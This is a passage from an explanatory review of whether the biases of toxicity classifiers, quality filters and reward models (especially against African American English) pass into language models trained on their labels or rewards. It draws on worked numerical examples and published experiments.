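The tags were the last of several changes. The researchers tested these by measuring how often a model complied with harmful requests after further training on harmless mathematics problems. A model pretrained on raw data complied 38.8% of the time. Training only on the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, presumably because the training data had left out the material the model was supposed to decline. Adding educational rewrites of unsafe text lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%. Moral lessons reduced it to 20.0%, and the tags, together with the search method that uses them, reduced it to 8.4%.

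To produce the labels behind these tags, Maini and colleagues ran two classifiers and took the higher score, because they cared more about missing unsafe text than about flagging safe text. They report that this labelled more harmless text as unsafe. The search method may make such errors matter more, because it discards half of the continuations however small their tag probabilities are. If a dialect raises a harmless continuation's probability from 0.1% to 0.3%, that can be enough to get it discarded. The researchers found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, but this test covered sensitive topics and provides little evidence about dialect.

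### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 sentences, 2% of them in a dialect. In both the dialect and the rest, 5% of sentences are toxic. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic sentences in each group, but it also flags 20% of harmless dialect sentences and only 4% of other harmless sentences.

| | Dialect | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Toxic and flagged | 800 | 39,200 |
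| Harmless but flagged | 3,800 | 37,240 |
| Total flagged | 4,600 | 76,440 |
| Total kept | 15,400 | 903,560 |

Filtering out the flagged sentences removes 23% of the dialect sentences and 7.8% of the others. The dialect makes up 5.68% of the flagged sentences and 1.68% of the kept ones, so the model learns a slightly lower frequency for the dialect than the 2% it would learn without filtering. It also has fewer examples from which to learn the dialect.

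With conditional training, the model sees all 20,000 dialect sentences, but it learns that the dialect is about 3.4 times as common after the "bad" token as after the "good" one. This association is misleading, because the dialect sentences are just as toxic as the others, not more so. When the model starts from "good", it should write the dialect 1.68% of the time, just as the filtered model would. It knows the dialect better than the filtered model does, but it also connects the dialect with bad text.

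Reward-weighted regression has a milder effect. If flagged sentences score 0.9 and the others 0.05, the dialect's share of the total weight is 1.82%.

Now suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless sentences in both groups. It makes 38,000 false positives, about 3,000 fewer than before. But the dialect now makes up exactly 2% of both the flagged and the kept sentences, so the control tokens carry no information about it. A developer who looked only at the classifier's overall accuracy would miss the difference between the two cases, because the total number of errors hardly changed.

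### Why random errors wash out

The same numbers show what a model learns from many noisy labels. Let *p* be the probability that a certain kind of sentence is toxic. Outside the dialect, the probability that the classifier flags it is

0.80*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) = 0.04 + 0.76*p*.

The errors narrow the range of flag probabilities from 0–100% to 4–80%, but a more toxic kind of sentence is always more likely to be flagged. A model with enough examples can therefore recover the right ranking from labels that are often wrong.

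For the dialect, the formula is 0.20 + 0.60*p*. A perfectly harmless dialect sentence has a 20% chance of being flagged, the same as a sentence outside the dialect with a 21% chance of being toxic. More data makes the model's estimate of the gap between 20% and 4% more precise but doesn't shrink the gap.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that a fixed classifier gives the same text the same label every time, so the usual theories of random label noise don't describe it well. Its errors are, strictly speaking, not random. In practice, their effect depends on whether the student (the model that learns from the labels) can find a pattern in the errors of the teacher (the classifier), as it can when they follow a dialect, a topic or the length of a text. Errors scattered over unrelated texts look like noise to the student.

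In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI compared teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. The students were simple classifiers that answered science questions using the internal features of a model from the GPT-4 family. In one version, each teacher used some of the same features as the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. These students were hardly more accurate than their teachers. In another version, the researchers took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the teachers' labels. Students trained on these were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

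In a third version, the researchers combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a teacher whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student trained on these labels ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips. It learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones, which is close to what the worked example predicts.

Burns and colleagues also tested mistakes that followed a simple rule, such as flipping the labels of the longest texts. The students learned these much faster than the natural mistakes of a small model. This result is directly relevant to quality classifiers with a length bias, such as the one trained on OpenOrca.

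### When a student corrects its teacher

The findings so far suggest that a model will learn any systematic error, but students sometimes do better than that. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a strong model, trained on a weaker model's labels, outperforms the weaker model. They measured it as the share of a gap:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

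where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to predict which of two answers people prefer. Toxicity labels also record people's reactions to a text, so recovery on them may be closer to 10% than to half.

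Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, even when they did better overall. In many cases, they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right on 70% of examples and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the teacher's mistakes on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which is encouraging because today's language models are much larger than the classifiers that label their data. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a term to the objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when it differs from the label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of the pretraining objectives above includes such a term.

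Lang and colleagues worked out a condition under which correction must occur. They call two texts neighbours if one is, for example, a paraphrase of the other. Suppose that the mislabelled texts have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student tends to give neighbours the same label. The student then can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without also getting many correctly labelled texts wrong, so the best fit to the labels overall is one that overrules the mistakes. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further conditions, they prove that

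student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the teacher + *α*(1 − 3*c*/2).

Here *α* is the teacher's error rate, and *c* measures how widely the correctly labelled texts are connected to the mislabelled ones. With no connections (*c* = 0), the bound isn't useful. When *c* is above two thirds, the last term is negative and the student can be more accurate than its teacher.

They tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude teacher, which labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The teacher was wrong on 11% of the negative reviews that it labelled, and the student on only about 4%. For positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The measured value of *c* was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the theory correctly predicted which mistakes the student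 would fix. This was one small experiment, but the uncorrected mistakes resemble those of Perspective. The teacher treated "horrible" in a favourable review as a sign of a negative one, much as Perspective treated "ass" in a harmless AAE sentence as a sign of toxicity.

The student also needs a suitable representation of text. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could copy the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". Their own student used features from a pretrained language model, which place sentences with similar meanings close together. For dialect, the effect depends on which sentences are close together in the model's features. If "I saw his ass yesterday" is close to "I saw him yesterday", the correct label on the second can outweigh the wrong label on the first. If the first is closer to other sentences containing "ass",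 most of its neighbours have the wrong label too.

Two theoretical papers add conditions about prior knowledge and the length of training. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student outperforms its teacher because pretraining has given it a skill the teacher lacks, and too much training on the teacher's labels can make it forget that skill. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that with plentiful data a student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse later. Both papers analyse very simple networks, but their results match what Burns and colleagues observed in large models, where a student with a much weaker teacher often improved at first and then declined before completing one pass through the data.

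Pretraining on classifier labels meets these conditions poorly. The model starts from random parameters, so it has no earlier knowledge to check the labels against and has to learn the language and the classifier's labels at the same time. It also sees an enormous number of labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should imitate the teacher perfectly. Filtering leaves even less room for correction, because a model can't correct the label on a sentence it never sees. It can only learn about the dialect from the sentences the filter kept.

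A student that passes these tests may still have the bias, because the tests measure accuracy. In the worked example, a student that had learned the labels perfectly would give a harmless dialect sentence a 20% chance of a flag. Since that is below one half, its yes-or-no answer would be "not toxic", and it would appear to have corrected all 3,800 of the classifier's mistakes on harmless dialect. But a language model uses the probabilities themselves when it writes. It would still rate a flag five times as likely after a harmless sentence in the dialect as after a harmless sentence outside it, so a search method like that of Maini and colleagues would steer it away from the dialect.

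## Do models pretrained on classifier-labelled text inherit its mistakes?

In the most direct test, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind pretrained one model on ordinary web text and three more on versions of that text filtered with Perspective. Heavy filtering made the models worse at predicting text in general, but the damage was greater for text about women than for text about men, and for AAE than for mainstream English. The researchers concluded that the classifier's bias had passed into the models. Some of their evidence for this is good and some is weak, and all of it comes from models that are very small by today's standards.

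### The DeepMind experiment

Welbl and colleagues trained four language models of the same design, each with 1.4 billion parameters, for 300,000 steps. They trained the first on all of C4, a corpus of about 365 million web documents. For the other three, they removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus, respectively.

These thresholds are very strict. The researchers note that 0.7 to 0.9 would be advisable for moderating content. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, the level researchers normally count as toxic, because a word list had already removed many pages with swear words and slurs. The strictest filter removed 78% of the corpus, so fewer than one in a hundred of the documents it removed were toxic by that standard.

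Filtering made the models less toxic. Given a harmless prompt and 25 attempts, the unfiltered model had a 44% chance of producing at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 17% for the most strictly filtered model. Human raters also found the filtered models' output less toxic.

To measure how much filtering hurt performance, Welbl and colleagues compared the models' losses on the same texts. The loss gap is the filtered model's loss minus the unfiltered model's. The table gives the losses themselves, and its last row shows a smaller model they trained on the whole corpus.

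| Model | C4 documents kept | Loss on C4 text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on C4 text scoring 0.5 or more | Loss on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, unfiltered | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417M, unfiltered | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

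Welbl and colleagues then measured loss gaps for text about different groups, using sentences from Wikipedia. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss gap was consistently larger for sentences about the women. Among four American ethnic groups, the gap was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, followed by Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans. The gap was also consistently larger for 10,000 tweets in African American English than for 10,000 in mainstream English. All these gaps grew as the filter became stricter.

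### Which text was lost, and how much

The strictest filter removed particular kinds of text and also left the model with less than a quarter of the corpus. A model trained on a random 22% of C4 would have shown how much of the damage came from the smaller corpus alone, but Welbl and colleagues reported no such model. They checked for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises a small dataset instead of learning general patterns, and saw no sign of it.

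Their figures still allow a rough check. The 417M model was trained on the full corpus but is weaker in general. Its loss is higher than the large unfiltered model's by similar amounts on the lowest-scoring documents (0.25) and the highest-scoring ones (0.29). The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the lowest-scoring documents and by 0.90 on the highest-scoring ones. A general decline in ability doesn't produce that pattern, so the choice of text must matter. Results at the 0.1 threshold also support this conclusion. That filter removed 43% of the documents but raised the loss on the lowest-scoring text by only 0.02, perhaps partly because such text made up more of what remained. The argument is indirect, because it uses a small model to stand in for a small corpus.

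Welbl and colleagues did not report the 417M model's results for each social group, so the check doesn't extend to the group results. If shrinking a corpus mainly worsens predictions of text that a model already predicts badly, the smaller corpus could explain the dialect result. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on mainstream ones, and only 0.07% of C4 documents are in AAE. But the smaller corpus couldn't explain the gender result, because the unfiltered model predicted both sets of sentences equally well. Nor could it explain the ethnicity result. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss under the unfiltered model than those about European Americans (3.46 compared with 3.68), yet filtering was followed by a larger rise in loss on them. The gender and ethnicity results are therefore better evidence of selective damage than the dialect result.

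Another weakness of the dialect result is that the two sets of tweets differed in content. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets and 15.4% of the mainstream ones above 0.5. Some of these scores are surely mistakes, but some of the tweets presumably contain abuse that the filter was supposed to remove. Even a filter that removed only abusive text would make a model worse at predicting abusive tweets. To show that the model inherited a mistake, the researchers would have had to measure the gap on harmless tweets alone.

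### An image filter that removed more women than men

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports a similar effect in image generation. OpenAI had trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images so that it could filter them out of the training data. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false positives, and most of the images it removed did not violate its content policy. The filters removed only about 5% of the data, so a smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the effect.

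OpenAI then trained two image models with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When the prompt was "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the training captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suggests two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. Only the second would be an inherited mistake, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on the next version of the image generator, again mentions both sexualised imagery of women and biases the filter may have learned.

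The caption figures also look too small to explain the pictures. A fall of 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man" lowers the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 9%, which wouldn't normally turn a majority of men into almost only men. Perhaps the filter removed female executives more often than women in general, or perhaps the model exaggerated the skew in its data. OpenAI gave no counts of the generated images, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

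The company corrected the skew by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and multiplied the image's contribution to training by

*P*(unfiltered | image) / *P*(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories of image rather than the filter's exact rule. With the weights applied, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and its images became much more like those of the unfiltered model on the prompts that had revealed the bias.

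Correcting the data largely corrected the behaviour, which is good evidence that the filter caused the skew and shows that the effect was reversible. But the method can only add weight to what the filter kept, and OpenAI had kept 95% of its images. If a text filter removed nearly everything in a dialect, there would be little left to reweight.

### How people judged the filtered models' output

Welbl and colleagues had annotators rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per continuation, because a loss gap doesn't directly measure what the model writes. They also tested methods that intervene while the model is writing, both alone and combined with filtered training data.

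High Perspective scores became much less reliable as these measures grew stronger. Among outputs that scored above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85, but the average human rating fell almost to zero. Most of these outputs were then false positives, including an advertisement for a double bass course that scored 0.95. There were few such outputs to judge, and with all the measures combined, only three of the sampled texts were in the highest score range.

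Once a model stops writing insults, one would expect most of its remaining high-scoring outputs to be the classifier's mistakes, even if the model had inherited nothing from the classifier.

The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's and 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. If 1,000 of the unfiltered model's outputs scored above 0.5, about 41 would contain the word. If filtering left those 41 alone but reduced the other 959 to 95, the word's share would rise to 30% even though the model used it as often as before.

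A model that had inherited Perspective's bias against the word should use it less. Welbl and colleagues report how often the word appears overall in the unfiltered model's outputs (0.7%) but not in the filtered model's. The 30.2% figure is therefore evidence about Perspective's errors and provides little evidence about inheritance. It is rough evidence even about Perspective. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

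Welbl and colleagues also gave the models the beginnings of tweets in both dialects. Here human ratings and Perspective disagreed.

| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | Mainstream prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Chance of at least one output that Perspective scores as toxic | 72% | 59% |
| Threshold 0.05 | Chance of at least one output that Perspective scores as toxic | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered | Average human toxicity rating (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
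| Threshold 0.05 | Average human toxicity rating (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective, both models responded more toxically to AAE, and the relative difference was larger after filtering. The human raters found no clear difference for either model, but they rated only 100 outputs per model and dialect, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could have missed a modest one. The researchers did not tell the raters about dialect. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators who were not told about dialect were more likely to call AAE tweets offensive. If the same effect occurred here, it should have raised the toxicity ratings for outputs after AAE prompts, but those ratings were not clearly higher.

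The main sign of inheritance is therefore that the filtered model became worse at predicting the language of people who write in AAE. It did not become noticeably ruder to them. Welbl and colleagues describe "a transfer of toxicity classifier bias onto LMs", and their results support this claim in this limited sense. Even a small loss gap wouldn't have ruled out a bias, because what a model writes can change a lot with little change in loss.

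### Steering the output without changing the model

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), from earlier in the same year, reports a much more dramatic result, but it isn't about pretraining. The paper compares four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Only one of them, fine-tuning on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, changes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

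The other three methods intervene while the model generates text, without changing its weights. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state at each step. GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller language model that the researchers had trained on non-toxic text. Output filtering generates ten texts and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

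Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless tweets in mainstream English, on versions of the same tweets in African American English, and on other harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Output filtering isn't in the table because it doesn't affect perplexity.

| Method | Changes GPT-2's weights? | Mainstream English | AAE | Minority identity terms | AAE divided by mainstream |
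|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62 | 193 | 129 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 156 | 540 | 425 | 3.5 |
| PPLM | No | 133 | 425 | 555 | 3.2 |
| GeDi | No | 95 | 328 | 384 | 3.5 |

With GeDi, the ratio of AAE to mainstream perplexity rose from 3.1 to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5 as Xu and colleagues gave the second model more influence. This shows that a biased steering signal can make a system almost unable to continue text in a dialect. But GPT-2's weights never changed, and setting the second model's influence to zero restores the ratio of 3.1. The result is therefore evidence of bias reaching a system's output, but it doesn't show what a model learns from labelled data.

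Fine-tuning, the relevant case for inheritance, raised the ratio only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.5. Its effect on identity terms was clearer. Perplexity rose by a factor of 3.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, about the same as on toxic tweets (3.2) and more than on harmless mainstream tweets (2.5). This suggests that bias in the labels can pass into a model's weights.

Two things limit that conclusion. First, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments but tested it on tweets, and they acknowledge that some of the increase probably comes from this mismatch. They could have measured how much by also fine-tuning a model on a random selection of the same comments. Second, the labels came from human annotators rather than a fixed classifier. They are part of Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, which was used to train several toxicity classifiers, so the experiment tests whether the annotators'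 bias can reach a language model, but not whether a classifier passes it on.

Crowd-workers also compared continuations from the four methods with those of the original GPT-2, for 50 prompts in each dialect. They generally rated the detoxified output lower in quality when the prompt was in AAE, and the largest drop was in how well the text stayed on topic. Xu and colleagues did not test models that generate text conditional on a label, but they expect the same kinds of bias in them. Such models would include those that Korbak and colleagues trained with "good" and "bad" tokens.

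### Quality filters and social groups

Most of the evidence on quality classifiers concerns which texts they select, not what models learn from those texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, which they linked to census data by school ZIP code. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to count as high quality.

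Subject and style may explain part of this. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. First- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the scores did not match other measures of quality, such as literary awards or the factual reliability of news sources. *AboutMe* (2024) also studies filters, grouping websites by how their authors describe themselves.

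These studies show whose writing a filter tends to select. To find out whether a model inherits this bias, researchers would need to train one model on text the filter had selected and another on an equally large random sample, then compare their losses on articles from rich and poor areas. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for a quality filter. The result is hard to guess, because a model trained on few teenagers' articles about food might still learn to predict them well from similar text.

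The closest substitute is *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), which collected 3,405 harmless sentences with queer slang and used them to test one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on 25 different data mixtures. It measured bits per byte, a form of loss that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Models whose data included a Common Crawl mixture generally predicted the slang better than those with a FineWeb mixture. Mixtures can differ in their sources as well as their filters, so this doesn't isolate any one classifier's effect.

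Veloso and colleagues also ran two toxicity classifiers over the sentences. With a threshold of 0.5, Dolma's classifier wrongly flagged 7.8% of them and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.2%. The slang that the models handled worst was a poor match for the slang that the classifiers flagged most, which suggests that these errors didn't largely determine what the models had learned. Dolma's classifier gave its highest scores to gay men's slang, while the models did worst on non-binary and drag slang. Some drag terms did get high toxicity scores, but their rarity on the web could also explain the models' trouble with them. Whichever of the 25 mixtures they were trained on, the models did worse on slang from African American and Latino communities than on other queer slang, which suggests that much of the problem doesn't depend on any single filter.

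### Current models

Nobody seems to have run a test like DeepMind's on a large recent model. Stranisci and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically assessed the wider effects of modern filters on how social groups are represented. Stranisci and Hardmeier had earlier found that harm filters make vulnerable groups rarer in the training data, but this too is a finding about the data, not about models trained on it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) concludes that content filters significantly affect a model's later behaviour, and that fine-tuning reduces these effects but doesn't eliminate them. This makes it more plausible that models inherit a classifier's mistakes, although the finding doesn't separate the effects of mistaken removals from those of correct ones.

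Current models still perform differently across dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 families on the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and in AAE, and every family did worse in AAE. Filters may contribute to this gap, but so may the scarcity of AAE on the web, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate these two possible causes.

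Yang also compared gradients (the directions in which training on different texts changes a model's weights) in nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The same problem written in two dialects produced less similar gradients than two unrelated documents in mainstream English. If this also holds for ordinary web text, extra text in mainstream English would be a poor substitute for the AAE that a filter removes.

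It is also uncertain how far DeepMind's figures apply to today's filters, because filters vary so much in how much text they remove. The toxicity filters for Dolma and Apertus removed only about 5% to 7% of the text, so DeepMind's mildest filter, which removed 15%, is a better guide to their effects than its strictest one. Quality filters can remove much more, and FineWeb-Edu's removed a larger share than any filter DeepMind tested.

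## Does the same happen when the classifier's score is the reward?

A scorer's bias can affect a language model more strongly as a reward than as a filter, because reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Experiments published in 2026 show that policies learn a reward model's bias towards long answers. There is much less evidence about dialect. Several reward models score AAE differently from mainstream English, but nobody seems to have trained a policy on one of them and checked how it writes AAE, or how well it answers people who use it.

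### How a score steers a policy

Developers who train a policy against a reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) showed why in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, where they rewarded GPT-2 with a toxicity classifier's score. Without the penalty, the model's text broke down into repetitions such as "cour cour cour".

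Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>0</sub>).

Here *π* is the policy and *π*<sub>0</sub> the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and *β* sets the price of moving. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the policy that does best on this objective. Its probability for an answer *y* with reward *r*(*y*) is proportional to

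*π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

For any two answers to the same prompt, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(difference in reward/*β*). Suppose two answers have the same content, but one is in mainstream English and the other in AAE, and the scorer gives the mainstream one 0.2 more. If *β* is 0.1, the odds shift toward mainstream English by a factor of *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If the starting model answered a prompt in AAE 20% of the time, the trained model would do so about 3% of the time. With a *β* of 0.05 the share would fall to about 0.5%, and with a *β* of 1 it would still be about 17%.

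The scores of most reward models also imply how often people would prefer one answer to another. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.2 means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 55% of the time. A policy that began by giving both answers equal odds would end up choosing that answer 88% of the time, so training can turn a slight majority preference into a strong one.

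A toxicity classifier's errors can be much larger than 0.2. Perspective's scores for Sap and colleagues' two versions of "I saw him yesterday" were 0.89 apart. If a developer used the negative of that score as the reward, with a *β* of 0.1, the odds between the two versions would shift by a factor of about 7,300. Reward-weighted regression, one of the pretraining objectives that Korbak and colleagues tested, uses the same exponential, but their *β* of 1 made its effect much smaller.

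The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training usually stops well short of it. Reward models also use different scales, so a gap of 0.2 may be large on one and trivial on another. Finally, training can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, and a chatbot that never answers in AAE produces no AAE answers for the scorer to mark down.

### Errors that cancel out

Some errors in a reward have no effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. This also holds within a single prompt, so the policy learns nothing if a reward model lowers the scores of all answers by the same amount whenever the question is in AAE. But if the reward model gives lower scores to answers written in AAE, the policy learns to avoid them.

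GRPO, a common training method, has this cancellation built in. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the method standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes any shift that the whole group shares, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the remaining differences. If a group contains eight equally good answers, four in AAE and four in mainstream English, the AAE answers end up with a reward of −1 and the others with +1, whether the scorer's bias was 0.2 or 0.002. Real answers also differ in quality, which dilutes the effect.

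*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes another error that can pass from a reward model to the policy. A reward model may score a warm tone highly when the prompt mentions one social group and a plain list highly when it mentions another. The rewards for each prompt look reasonable on their own, but the policy learns to treat the two groups differently.

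The formula also implies that an unbiased reward does not correct the bias in a starting model, because two equally good answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as before training.

### How reward models score AAE

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of dialect bias in reward models. The researchers used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE using ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules, then checked how often 17 reward models still gave the better answer the higher score.

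All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one of the serious failures, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, and the model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the number when the exchange was in mainstream English, but lower when it was in AAE. A policy trained on such scores would get worse guidance about AAE conversations. The test assumes that people's preferences between two answers stay the same after translation, which Mire and colleagues checked only on a small scale.

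They then compared scores for the same text in the two dialects, and the results depended heavily on whether a machine or a person wrote the AAE. On the machine-translated texts, every model scored mainstream English higher, with large effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets with a mainstream rewrite, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference.

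The table gives results for five of the models. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that mainstream English scored higher.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy on AAE | Machine-translated pairs | Human-written pairs | Answers to the same AAE prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | −2 points (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | −4 points | 0.87 | −0.26 | 0.72 |
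| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | −5 points | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | −5 points | 0.47 | −0.65 | 0.47 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | −6 points | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

SOLAR's bias reverses between the two kinds of text, so the broad conclusion that reward models score AAE lower is hard to sustain. The experiment shows only that they give lower scores to chatbot answers that a rule-based program has rewritten. In an earlier validation, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated text with the spelling changes about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the penalty may be for odd text in general. A useful control would be mainstream answers with an equal number of misspellings unrelated to AAE.

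The results from the human-written pairs are also inconclusive, because the pairs had no prompts. The models scored each tweet as an answer to an empty message, which is unlike a reward model's usual input.

The last column of the table comes closest to what happens in training, because it compares two answers to the same prompt. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored the mainstream English answer higher than the AAE one, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A policy trained on these scores should move towards answering AAE speakers in mainstream English. But this result also depends on the rule-based translations, and the behaviour may not be a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

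### A second test, with smaller and less stable effects

Yang tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in mainstream English and once with it in AAE. The average scores differed significantly for eight of the ten models, but Yang found no general penalty on AAE.

The direction of the gap depended on the task. Averaged across the models, answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher when the problem was in mainstream English. Answers to logic and planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 higher when the problem was in AAE. The difference for mathematics was not significant. All the effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. In the models from the research institute AI2, the average gap was 0.41 in favour of mainstream English with the base version of Llama 8B, and 0.19 in favour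 of AAE after instruction tuning.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens that occurred only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This rules out the explanation that reward models score AAE words lower wherever they appear. The result is weak evidence about dialect in running text, since neither "lil" nor "Calculate" is a sensible answer to the question.

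The two papers can both be right, because they changed different parts of the conversation. The scores moved a lot when Mire and colleagues rewrote the answers, but only a little, and in no consistent direction, when Yang rewrote only the question. The papers also used different reward models and different kinds of text. Where Mire and colleagues used AAE written by people, their results were about as mixed as Yang's.

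The difference in design matters more for inheritance than the difference in results. If a reward model scores the same answer differently under two versions of a question, that error cancels in training. It would reach the policy only if the question's dialect also changed which of several answers scored highest, which Yang did not test. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is better evidence on that point. Yang's more modest conclusion, that these reward models' preferences are too unstable to correct the gaps between dialects that a model has after pretraining, holds up well.

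### Values that come from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, so some of the reward model's biases come from that language model rather than from the people who compared the answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary.

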